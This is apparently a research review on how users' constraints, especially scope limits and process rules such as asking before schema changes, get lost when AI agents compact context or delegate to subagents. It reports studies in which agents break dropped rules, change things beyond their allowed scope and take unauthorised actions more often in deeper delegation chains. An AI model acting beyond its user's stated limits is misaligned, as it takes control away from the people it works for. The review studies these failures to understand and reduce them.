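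Summary length is a separate factor, which Chen tested directly. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. This is better evidence that shortening a summary makes it omit the rule than the earlier comparisons are, because the format or framing also changed in those.

### Extracting constraints separately

Wang and colleagues got much better results by not relying on the summariser to preserve instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that should outlast the current task. It writes each one as a single sentence on a separate list, with a short quotation as evidence. The harness adds this list to the end of every summary.

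The list contained 90.3% of the constraints in the chat histories, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. With the list attached, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Simply asking the summariser to preserve constraints did far worse on the same chat histories, so the separate step seems to matter.

The test suited the extractor, though, because the constraints opened with "For the rest of this session". The extractor is prompted to check whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and it rejects instructions that belong only to the current task. In the export example, it might reject "add no new dependencies" and would almost certainly reject the 5-second limit. To use the same method for briefs, an orchestrator would need a broader definition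 of what to extract.

### Stronger models and real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on programming jobs long enough to trigger compaction naturally. The program-rebuilding task banned copying and internet use and required an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Later summaries lost more rules than early ones, so part of the difference between models may come from how often each one compacted. A human check of 110 summaries found that when the judge made mistakes, it mostly counted missing rules as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

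The researchers also examined 44 recorded sessions in which real users worked with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated and that still applied when compaction began, and a second call judged whether the next summary preserved each one. It found that 81% had survived. The kind of constraint made a large difference:

- Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify something to build or how it should behave.
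- They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how the agent should work, such as pausing for review between phases.
- They dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may change.

These percentages come from small counts, with 6.2% being 6 of 96 constraints and 35.9% being 14 of 39. When a judge from another model family repeated the work, the overall loss rate rose to 24.5% and the last two categories swapped places, but feature requirements still had the lowest loss rate by a wide margin.

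This is the most direct evidence that goals survive better than limits, because the same summaries contained both. In the export example, administrators-only access is a feature requirement, the duty to ask about the schema is a process instruction, and the bans on new dependencies and edited tests are scope exclusions. If a brief lost criteria at these rates, and each loss were independent, all three limits would survive about one time in four. This figure is only illustrative, because briefs may lose criteria at different rates and a summariser that drops one limit may be more likely to drop others.

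### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two headline figures come from very different tests, which may be why they seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open-weight models, and their average included two methods that don't use a language model to write the summary. Salle and colleagues sampled sessions from Claude Code, a commercial coding tool. Such differences could matter a lot. In the earlier table, retention on the research histories went from 1.1% to 98.0% when the model, prompt and history length changed.

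The constraints differed too. The 17% figure is for side constraints that the researchers inserted into unrelated histories. Over a third of the constraints behind the 81% figure were feature requirements, which a model needs to continue the job. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because even process instructions and scope exclusions survived about 64% of the time.

Real users state constraints throughout a session, while the test constraints were inserted at the very start of 100,000 or more tokens of text. In the tool-use test, changing only a constraint's position more than doubled retention.

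Finally, the judges applied different standards. GPT-5.4 counted a constraint as kept only if the summary stated it as an instruction or requirement, though a paraphrase was enough. The judge of the Claude Code sessions also accepted a constraint that the summary "clearly implies". For the three rules in the programming task, Salle and colleagues used a stricter judge, which counted a rule as dropped unless the summary stated it explicitly.

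No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Neither figure is a general loss rate for compaction, let alone for briefs. The difference between kinds of criteria is more likely to hold in other settings, because it appears within a single set of summaries scored by the same judge.

### Saving the full history

Keeping the original history available, so that agents can look up what a summary lost, showed no sign of a benefit in a small test by Salle and colleagues. Before each compaction, they wrote the entire history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. Scores on a benchmark of reproducing research papers stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The fall may be partly noise, because the test covered only three papers, with two runs for each set-up.

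Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *CliffCompaction*. They argue that a model treats a mostly correct summary as complete, so it doesn't go back to the sources. Their method shortens or drops old material but never rephrases it, and keeps the user's first message in full. With GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code, it solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 71.0% for the built-in summaries at a similar context size. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether the method preserved side constraints better.

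The file-saving result has the same limitation. It suggests that agents don't gain much from having a copy of everything available, but the scores don't measure whether an agent would look up a forgotten rule. The result is a reason for caution about using shared files to make up for what briefs leave out, though a short file of criteria differs from a long log of everything that has happened.

### Does losing a rule lead to breaking it?

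In Chen's experiment, agents were much more likely to break a rule if compaction had dropped it. Three judges examined 81 episodes after compaction. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where it survived, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. Salle and colleagues found only a weak connection. In the programming task, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a preserved rule in 0.3%. In the Claude Code sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance.

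The experiments differ in how often the rule became relevant. Chen ended each episode with a request that would naturally lead the model to break the rule. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Violations also depend on whether the model would have behaved well without the rule. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing secrets.

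Criteria specific to one user or organisation, such as "Ask me before you change the database schema", are most at risk because the model has no reason to follow them unless it is told to.

### Handoffs between agents

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured similar losses in messages from one agent to another, so their study, *Facts Without Rules*, is more directly relevant to briefs. They wrote 36 scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and customer support. Each contained facts that the next agent needed, some sensitive information, and "boundary markers" that limited how the agent could use that information, such as "do not include in the final report". Most markers are side constraints, though some only record that a fact is uncertain or that someone shared it in private.

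The researchers compared five handoff formats. They scored each marker 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. The averages were:

| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Short free text | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Free text, with an instruction to preserve markers | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
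| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The instruction to preserve markers clearly helped DeepSeek, which had done worst without it. It made little difference to Qwen3, and GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower with it. The typed schema, a form with dedicated fields for facts, markers and context, beat free text only for DeepSeek. The earlier finding was more encouraging, since a format with fields for a blocker kept more blockers in force, but a model won't necessarily fill in a constraint field properly.

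These scores are high partly because the task was easy. The source transcripts averaged only 29 words, and GPT-5-mini's free-text handoffs were about three times as long. When the researchers limited the handoffs to 25 words, the marker scores fell to 0.69 for GPT-5-mini, 0.58 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen3, while the scores for ordinary facts stayed at 0.97 or above. The models kept nearly all the facts but often dropped the limits on their use. The result doesn't seem to depend on the researchers' own scenarios, since marker survival fell to 0.28 under compression on 493 examples from another team's privacy benchmark.

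Among the markers, explicit restrictions survived better than softer notes. In 25-word summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.87 on bans on disclosure and 0.81 on limits on the audience, but 0.48 on expressions of uncertainty and 0.29 on notes that someone had shared a fact privately. Labelling the markers as instructions instead of context, without changing their content, had no consistent effect.

A marker also has to be clear enough for the receiving agent to act on. With no marker, GPT-5-mini revealed the sensitive fact in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6 and an explicit constraint to 2. The other two models followed the same pattern. An orchestrator that turns a firm restriction into a general appeal for care could therefore remove most of the restriction's protection.

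The best result came from giving every fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek then leaked nothing in 48 outputs each. But the researchers had filled in these lists from their own answer key, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would fill them in correctly. When they reversed the permissions but kept the same form, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs, as often as with no marker. With 10% of the permission labels wrong, each model leaked in 4 of 48.

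## Does every extra layer of delegation lose more?

Most of the loss rates so far come from a single summary or handoff. In a deeper delegation chain, a subagent splits up its own task and writes new briefs from a brief that was already a restatement. Even small losses at each handoff could then add up.

### The simplest model

Suppose each hop loses any given criterion with probability *e*. The criterion survives the first hop with probability 1 − *e*. It then faces the same risk again, so it survives two hops with probability (1 − *e*)² and *k* hops with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ. If the user has *m* criteria, there are *m* × *k* chances to lose one, and the chance that all of them survive is:

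P(all survive) = (1 − *e*)ᵐᵏ

If each hop has a 3% chance of losing any given criterion, a criterion has a 91% chance of surviving three hops (0.97³), which is as deep as Claude Code goes by default. With ten criteria, the chance that all of them survive three hops is 40% (0.97³⁰), compared with 74% for one hop and 54% for two.

This calculation assumes that every criterion is equally likely to be lost. Suppose instead that seven of the ten describe the goal and the product and always survive, while the other three are limits with a 10% loss rate per hop. The average loss rate is still 3%, and the chance that all ten survive three hops hardly changes, at 39%. But every lost criterion is now a limit, so someone who inspects only the product would find nothing wrong, even though 61% of the chains have lost at least one limit. The gap between limits and other criteria could be even wider. At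 the loss rates from the Claude Code sessions, which come from compaction, a feature requirement would survive three hops 83% of the time and a limit about 26%.

The formula assumes that every hop has the same loss rate, that losses are independent, and that a lost criterion never comes back. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

### Loss of control in firms

Economists have long used the same formula for companies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. If *a* is the same at every step, the lowest level of a firm with *n* levels satisfies *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the top manager's intentions. Williamson argued that this limits how large a firm can usefully grow. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*,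 give an example with unequal steps. If 90% of the instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker gets 85.5% of the original instructions.

Williamson's evidence included experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass texts and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains could be quite satisfied with their work, believing they had left out only inessential matters. An orchestrator makes much the same mistake when it treats the schema rule as inessential and omits it from the export brief.

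A firm can avoid extra levels by giving each manager more subordinates, but each subordinate then gets less of the manager's attention. An orchestrator may face a similar choice between writing many briefs itself and adding a layer of subagents to write some of them.

Williamson's critics questioned whether these losses limit a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, argued that this depends on how supervision works, and that there is no limit if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain instead of multiplying. The difference is small for short chains. With a 3% loss per hop, three hops lose 9% if the losses add and 8.7% if they multiply.

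Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both objections. They also think it would be odd to assume that an instruction garbled at one level could still reach the worker correctly. This view is reasonable for a worker who knows only what the manager says, but less so for an agent that can read the code.

### What the data-processing inequality does and doesn't imply

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, also suggests that longer chains are worse. Suppose an orchestrator writes a brief *B*₁ from the user's request *R*, and a subagent writes a second brief *B*₂ from *B*₁ alone. Then:

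*I*(*R*; *B*₂) ≤ *I*(*R*; *B*₁)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The second brief can't contain more information about the request than the first. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that one agent with the full context can do at least as well as several agents that work from messages. *PACE* (2026) adds that in practice this holds only if both have the same total reasoning budget and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows.

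The theorem allows for hops that lose nothing, because its two sides are equal if each agent copies the request into its brief. It also doesn't imply that lost information matters. In the earlier example, a brief for the help text can omit the schema rule without harm.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, define a loss that counts only relevant information:

Δ = *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*) − *I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*)

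*M* is the first agent's whole context, *m* is its message, *X* is the next agent's subtask and *Y* is the result it should produce. Δ is never negative, and it is zero if the message keeps everything in *M* that helps with *Y*. In their theory, a handoff is worthwhile when the clutter it removes outweighs Δ multiplied by a factor that grows with the model's ability. Weak models gain more from short messages because they struggle with clutter, while strong models have more to lose from a bad summary because they could have used the full context. Their 18 comparisons, across five benchmarks and three models, broadly fit this pattern.

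They also show that a message can be good enough for the next agent but not for the one after it. In the export example, the orchestrator might delegate to a planner, which then delegates the database work. The planner can write a sensible plan without the schema rule, so by this measure the brief it received might have lost nothing. But the database agent needs the rule, and the planner can't pass it on if the orchestrator left it out.

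The inequality applies only when an agent's brief is its sole source, so it doesn't cover a subagent that can also read the project's CLAUDE.md file or ask the user. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) distinguish two ways for an agent to improve a decision based on reports. It can reason better about what the reports contain, which helps only up to a limit, or it can go back to the source, which raises that limit. For example, a subagent couldn't learn from the export brief, however long it reasoned, that this user wants to be asked about schema changes.

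They also show that equally short messages can differ in value. In their example, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist could report whether one named provider is available, or whether any provider is. With a "yes" to the first, the coordinator can complete the plan at once, while with a "yes" to the second, it only learns which record to open. Similarly, a brief that mentions the user's rule about the schema without stating it still gives the subagent a reason to ask.

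### Telephone games

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested repeated rewriting by having language models pass texts along chains of 50 steps, with each step starting from the previous one's output. Some changes were hard to see after one step but obvious later. Texts drifted least when models were told to rephrase without changing the meaning, and more when they were told to continue the text or take inspiration from it.

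Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English texts into other languages and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because his load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. A stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or modify details reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then held steady.

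A follow-up paper, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), found that a model that always picks the most likely next word soon falls into a loop when it repeatedly rephrases a sentence. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, new wordings kept appearing for longer. A text can therefore reach a form that a model barely changes, which doesn't fit a constant loss rate.

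These experiments are useful history, but we can't infer much from them about delegation today. Most of the models were small and are now old, and translating a text through Thai a hundred times is unlike how anyone passes on a brief.

### Are losses concentrated at the first handoff?

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) ran a newer test with messages much more like a brief. Each contained twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and passed through six agents. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue all of it in a set format. The strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops in every format. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%.

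The results also let us check the assumption that every hop loses the same proportion of facts. If it held, the share left after six hops would be the share left after the first hop raised to the sixth power.

| Model and format | Kept after one hop | Predicted after six | Actual after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, key-value list | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| Weak, prose with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
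| Weak, JSON with fixed fields | 80% | 26% | 75% |
| Weak, key-value list | 77% | 20% | 62% |

The prediction is close for prose but far too pessimistic for the structured formats. Converting prose into a rigid format loses a lot at the start, but copying that format afterwards is easier. This suggests that an orchestrator's first brief may deserve the most care.

Zeng also gave the strong model an analysis task at each hop. Its messages grew by 24–53%, but its accuracy didn't detectably change. The main limitation is that every agent was told to pass on the complete handoff, whereas an orchestrator chooses what each subagent needs. According to Zeng, Ao and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy in delegated work fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. He attributes the difference to the agents in Ao's study transforming the content instead of relaying it.

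### Can a later agent restore what was lost?

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* studied agents that leave 300-character notes about an unfamiliar world, and directly measured how often a note supplied a fact missing from the one before. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did in 89% of cases. When a note lacked a fact, the next one supplied it in 14% of cases.

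Restoration changes the formula. If *s*ₖ is the share of facts present after *k* hops, *e* is the loss rate and *r* is the restoration rate, then:

*s*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*s*ₖ + *r*(1 − *s*ₖ)

The share falls towards zero without restoration, but settles at *r* / (*r* + *e*) with it. If *e* is 11% and *r* is 14%, the share settles at 56%, ignoring the few facts that notes got wrong. In the experiment, it rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and stayed there.

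The agents could restore facts because each explored the world for itself. A coding agent can do something similar by reading the repository, and might notice that every other export uses UTC. But it is unlikely to learn from any file that the user wants to approve schema changes, so restoration would probably widen the gap between how well goals and limits survive delegation.

The same study shows why depth can still hurt performance. In the worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, it scored 1.65 out of 5 when each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own experience. When the writer could also read the full record of earlier lives, the score rose to 3.47, although the notes were no longer than before. A single agent with its whole history scored 4.24. Repeated summarising therefore accounted for about 70% of the loss, compared with 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker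 GPT-5.6 Terra. An extra layer seems to do the most harm when its agent knows earlier work only from the last summary.

### Shared errors

The formula also assumes that losses are independent. Orchestrators and subagents often run on the same model, so they may well treat the same criteria as unimportant. In an extreme case, the same 3% of criteria would always vanish at the first hop and the rest would never vanish, so each criterion would have a 97% chance of surviving at any depth. Losses could also come in groups, because a careless brief may leave out several criteria together. If each hop had a 3% chance of losing all ten criteria and otherwise lost none, all ten would survive three hops 91% of the time instead of 40%, but every failure would lose all ten.

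Using different models doesn't reliably prevent this loss. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed two models in a translation chain, the results were worse than with either model alone when translating through French, and between the two when translating through Thai.

### Facts lost between agents

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, compared three ways to organise the same work. Agents handled simulated bank customers and had to follow rules on identity checks and money laundering. In the first set-up, a single agent did everything. In the second, work passed through a pipeline of intake, research and decision stages. In the third, an orchestrator used subagents with limited tools. They counted how often a relevant fact that an agent had discovered went missing from the handoffs. The results below are for tasks in which the fact had to cross two boundaries between agents to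 reach the one that needed it, except in the single-agent set-up, which has no boundaries.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's loss rates are zero by definition, since it has no handoff in which to lose a fact. The pipeline and the orchestrator had the same number of boundaries but different loss rates, so that number alone may not be enough to predict the loss. With so few cases, though, the difference could be due to chance.

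Some agents failed to escalate a case because the handoff left out a warning sign. Others escalated needlessly because it left out evidence that cleared the customer, such as a date of birth that didn't match the person on a watch list. This resembles the lost exception in the export example.

The experiment is weak evidence about criterion drift. Only 8 of 596 runs (1.3%) finished the task, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly, so the results mostly describe agents that were failing anyway. The experiment also tracked findings that agents passed to each other, not instructions passed down. Every agent had the bank's full policy in its context, so no handoff could lose the rules.

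In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents stay within users' limits. They found unauthorised actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three, though the deeper systems also had more agents and handoffs.

### Do better models solve the problem?

Better models lower the loss rate. GPT-4.1-mini lost far fewer facts than Qwen2.5-32B, and Zeng's strong model passed on the complete handoff almost perfectly. But the improvement depends on every agent in the chain, and developers often use cheaper models for subagents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested orchestrators that relied on subagents to read stored documents, including an untrustworthy one. Delegation added no errors when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator. Weaker subagents mentioned the warning sign in only 96 of 180 reports, and the orchestrator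 accepted the false claim 75 times. This study, too, tested how subagents report findings to an orchestrator, not how an orchestrator passes criteria to subagents.

The strongest models also still lose information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, GPT-6 Astra lost 19% of what it had learned. Most of that loss occurred in harder worlds than the ones where weaker models lost the most. As models improve, people will probably give them harder jobs, where it is less obvious which criteria a subagent will need.

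The evidence therefore suggests a lower loss rate rather than no loss, and the rate has to be very low before extra layers stop mattering. For all ten criteria to survive three hops 95% of the time, the simple formula requires a loss rate of about 0.17% per hop, or one loss in roughly 600 opportunities. Shared errors and restoration would relax that requirement somewhat, but a result such as 1 loss in 30 still can't show whether a model has met it.

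## What has been observed in multi-agent coding systems?

Researchers can measure how much missing detail harms agents' code by running the finished program against tests. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) did this by having pairs of agents write one piece of software from less and less detailed instructions.

### Two agents writing one class

Each of the 51 tasks was a Python class from ClassEval, a benchmark in which every class has its own tests. A class groups data with the methods (functions) that use it, and a special method called the constructor sets up the data. In the two-agent set-up, each agent wrote about half of the methods without seeing the constructor or its partner's code, and the two halves were then combined. If one agent keeps job listings in a list and the other expects a dictionary, which finds each item by a key, the class will fail even if each half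 is sensible on its own.

Chacón Sartori made such clashes likely. One agent's system prompt told it to always store data as lists, and the other's told it to always use dictionaries. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class. It could see the constructor and had no instruction about lists or dictionaries. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The average shares of tests passed were:

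| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full descriptions only | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

The experimenter removed the detail on purpose, so these results measure the harm from leaving it out of a brief, not how often an orchestrator does so. They also cover only conditions on the product, not side constraints.

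The two-agent score fell from 58% to 25%, and the single agent's from 89% to 56%. Chacón Sartori describes the second decline as more graceful, which is true relative to where each score started. In percentage points, though, the declines are almost the same, at 34 and 33, so a thin specification hurt a single agent about as much as it hurt two. The two-agent score was roughly 30 points lower than the single agent's, and this gap didn't vary significantly across the four levels of detail.

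Removing the worked examples from the descriptions lowered the two agents' score by 15.2 points. The next step replaced descriptions that name the data structures to use ("add to the job_listings list") with simplified ones that don't ("publish positions"). This lowered the score by only 6.5 points, although the paper treats it as the critical step. The difference was larger when Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the examples then lowered the score by 24.4 points, and simplifying the descriptions lowered it by 4.9.

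A worked example gives an input and the exact result the method should return, so it is effectively a small test inside the specification. In a brief for the CSV export, the equivalent would be a sample row with its date written in UTC. But the experiment always removed detail in the same order, so it can't show whether the examples would have mattered as much if the descriptions had been removed first.

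### How much of the gap comes from missing information?

The single agent had an unfair advantage in the main experiment because it could see the constructor. A separate experiment on 50 tasks removed this advantage by showing the constructor to both set-ups, and then hiding it from both. The scores below are averages over the four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
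|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered the score by 11 points. Splitting the work between two agents lowered it by 16 points, even when both could see the constructor. Chacón Sartori attributes the first drop to unequal information and the second to coordination. Together, the two drops account for 27 of the 31 points between the best and worst conditions. The other 4 points arise because hiding the constructor lowered the score more for two agents than for one.

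If the 16 points are right, sending every subagent the same complete information wouldn't be enough to make their work fit together. But the figure probably also reflects the two agents' opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, which remained in place even while the experimenter told them to preserve the constructor they had been shown. The single agent had no conflicting instruction to overcome. Chacón Sartori argues that the biases stand in for differences that arise naturally when agents have different system prompts or habits. That's plausible, but two copies of the same model with ordinary prompts may well disagree less often. A pair of agents without the biases would be the natural comparison.

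The repeat with Haiku gave the same overall result, with a gap of 26 to 39 points over three runs. Both models are from the same company and are now old, and stronger ones might infer a shared design more reliably. With full specifications, the two agents splitting the work still beat the single agent on 14% of the tasks, apparently because a forced choice of data structure happened to suit the tests.

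### What did restoring the specification recover?

In a third experiment, with 53 tasks, two biased agents again worked from only method names and inputs. A merger agent then tried to combine their halves into a working class. Sometimes it also received the full specification, a report of conflicts between the halves, or both.

| What the merger agent received with the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
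| Bare specification | 52.7% |
| Bare specification and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

The full specification raised the merger's score by 36 points, to the level of a single agent that did the whole job with the full specification, which passed 88.3%. The conflict report didn't help with the bare specification and may have done slight harm with the full one. Knowing that two agents disagree about a data structure doesn't help much without a way to tell which one is right.

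The paper concludes that restoring the specification is enough to undo the damage. Another possible explanation is that the merger simply rewrote the class. It performed about as well as one agent with the same specification would, so the two original agents may have contributed very little. The user would still get a good result, but would have paid for three agents to do the work of one. The merger also needs the full specification, so an orchestrator that has lost the user's criteria through compaction couldn't repair its subagents' work this way.

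The conflict reports came from a program that compares the structure of the two halves without using a language model. With bare specifications, it flagged 30 tasks, 29 of which had failed, but it missed another 14 failures. With full specifications, more than half of the tasks it flagged had not failed. Such a program could warn, using little compute, that subagents have made incompatible choices, but it can't recover what their briefs should have included.

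### Failures in earlier systems

Chacón Sartori created the failures to study them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to classify failures that arose on their own. The team began with about 150 traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, from systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play the roles of a software company's staff. Human experts read the traces, named the kinds of failure they found, and refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A language model then used the resulting list of 14 failure types to label more than 1,600 traces.

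These types are the most relevant to success criteria, with their approximate shares of all labelled failures:

- Disobeying the task specification made up 12%.
- Losing the conversation history made up 3%.
- Failing to ask for clarification made up 7%.
- Withholding information from another agent made up 1%.
- Missing or incomplete verification made up 8%, and incorrect verification another 9%.

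The first figure includes every trace in which the agents' work violates a stated requirement, whether the requirement was lost along the way or the agent still had it, so it isn't a rate of criterion drift. The small share for withheld information is weak evidence that withholding is rare, because labellers notice an omission only if it seems to matter. These figures are also shares of failures, not of runs. Most of the systems used GPT-4o-generation models in fixed teams, whereas orchestrators now create subagents as they need them.

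*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in that more flexible arrangement. It isn't a repeat of the earlier study, and its 400 samples involve jobs such as downloading batches of files, tracing the cause of a system failure and writing literature surveys, rather than building software. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer directly, so its results depended on how it used its subagents. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50%, while Qwen3-30B scored 25%.

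A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining the results consistently got the lowest grades, but that doesn't rule out briefs as the main weakness. The grade for assigning work reflected whether the subagents were suitable and had clear responsibilities, and an orchestrator could do well on both while leaving out a user's condition.

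Delegation helped in some of these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33% as an orchestrator and 24% alone. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that suit delegation. Files to download, for example, don't have to share a data structure. Chacón Sartori did nearly the opposite by splitting a single class into alternating methods. The two results are compatible, and most real coding jobs probably fall between these two kinds of task.

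### How much should a subagent know?

People who build these systems have disagreed about whether to write better briefs or avoid relying on briefs at all. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against relying on them. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan compared delegation to a game of telephone.

Yan's example was a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background with green pipes, and another makes the bird. The first might produce something that looks like a Mario game, while the second draws a bird from a different game, even though both followed their instructions. Both would have known much more about the style if they had been given the name "Flappy Bird", so the mismatch is partly due to the orchestrator dropping a criterion when it split the request into parts.

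Yan's proposed remedy was to give subagents everything the main agent has seen, including the files it read, the questions it asked and the actions it took. The user's message alone isn't enough, because the main agent's actions reflect decisions that nobody wrote down. For example, if the main agent has already built three screens in one style, a subagent that sees that work can match it.

Even this doesn't help agents that work at the same time, since they can't see the decisions each other is making. Yan therefore preferred to run agents one after another, each with the full record of those before it. Chacón Sartori's results give this some support, because two agents that could both see the constructor still did worse than one. But the record soon outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a model to select what to keep. This brings back the risk that a summary drops the user's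 limits.

Yan also described an arrangement that some code editors used at the time, in which a capable model wrote instructions for an edit and a simpler model applied them. Yan said the edits often went wrong because the first model had left out an important detail, but gave no figures. Yan was describing Cognition's original position, which the company revised in 2026.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an orchestrator that at first gave its subagents short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". These were so vague that one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then told the orchestrator to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

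That list would have prevented the duplicated searches, but it may not preserve the limits the user set. In the export example, an orchestrator could state the objective, ask for a list of changed files, recommend the project's own libraries and tell the subagent to stay within the reports page. Those instructions would cover all four parts without mentioning that the user wants to approve schema changes. An orchestrator could include that rule under "clear boundaries", but it might just as easily take the phrase to mean the division of work between subagents.

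The two companies disagreed less than it seems, because they were mostly discussing different work. Anthropic used subagents to search for information, and acknowledged that most coding offers fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel. Yan was mainly worried about agents that make decisions separately, and he noted that Claude Code and a similar tool, OpenCode, restricted their subagents to reading. A subagent that only reads code can return a misleading report, but it can't add a column to a database. Claude Code's subagents can now edit files, so the restriction no longer protects its users by default.

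More recent experience suggests that users still overestimate what a subagent receives. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes using Claude Code with skills, which are files of guidance for a particular kind of work. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, assumed that a skill active in the main conversation would also apply to the subagents, but it applied only if the orchestrator passed it on.

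The engineer first considered approving every brief before the orchestrator sent it, but he expected that he would soon be approving them without reading. Instead, he had the orchestrator name the skills relevant to each task and point the subagent to the files. This is one person's account, and he didn't measure how well the change worked. It shows how guidance can go missing without anyone deciding to drop it, because he thought subagents inherited it and the orchestrator had no instruction to pass it on.

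### The deleted home directory

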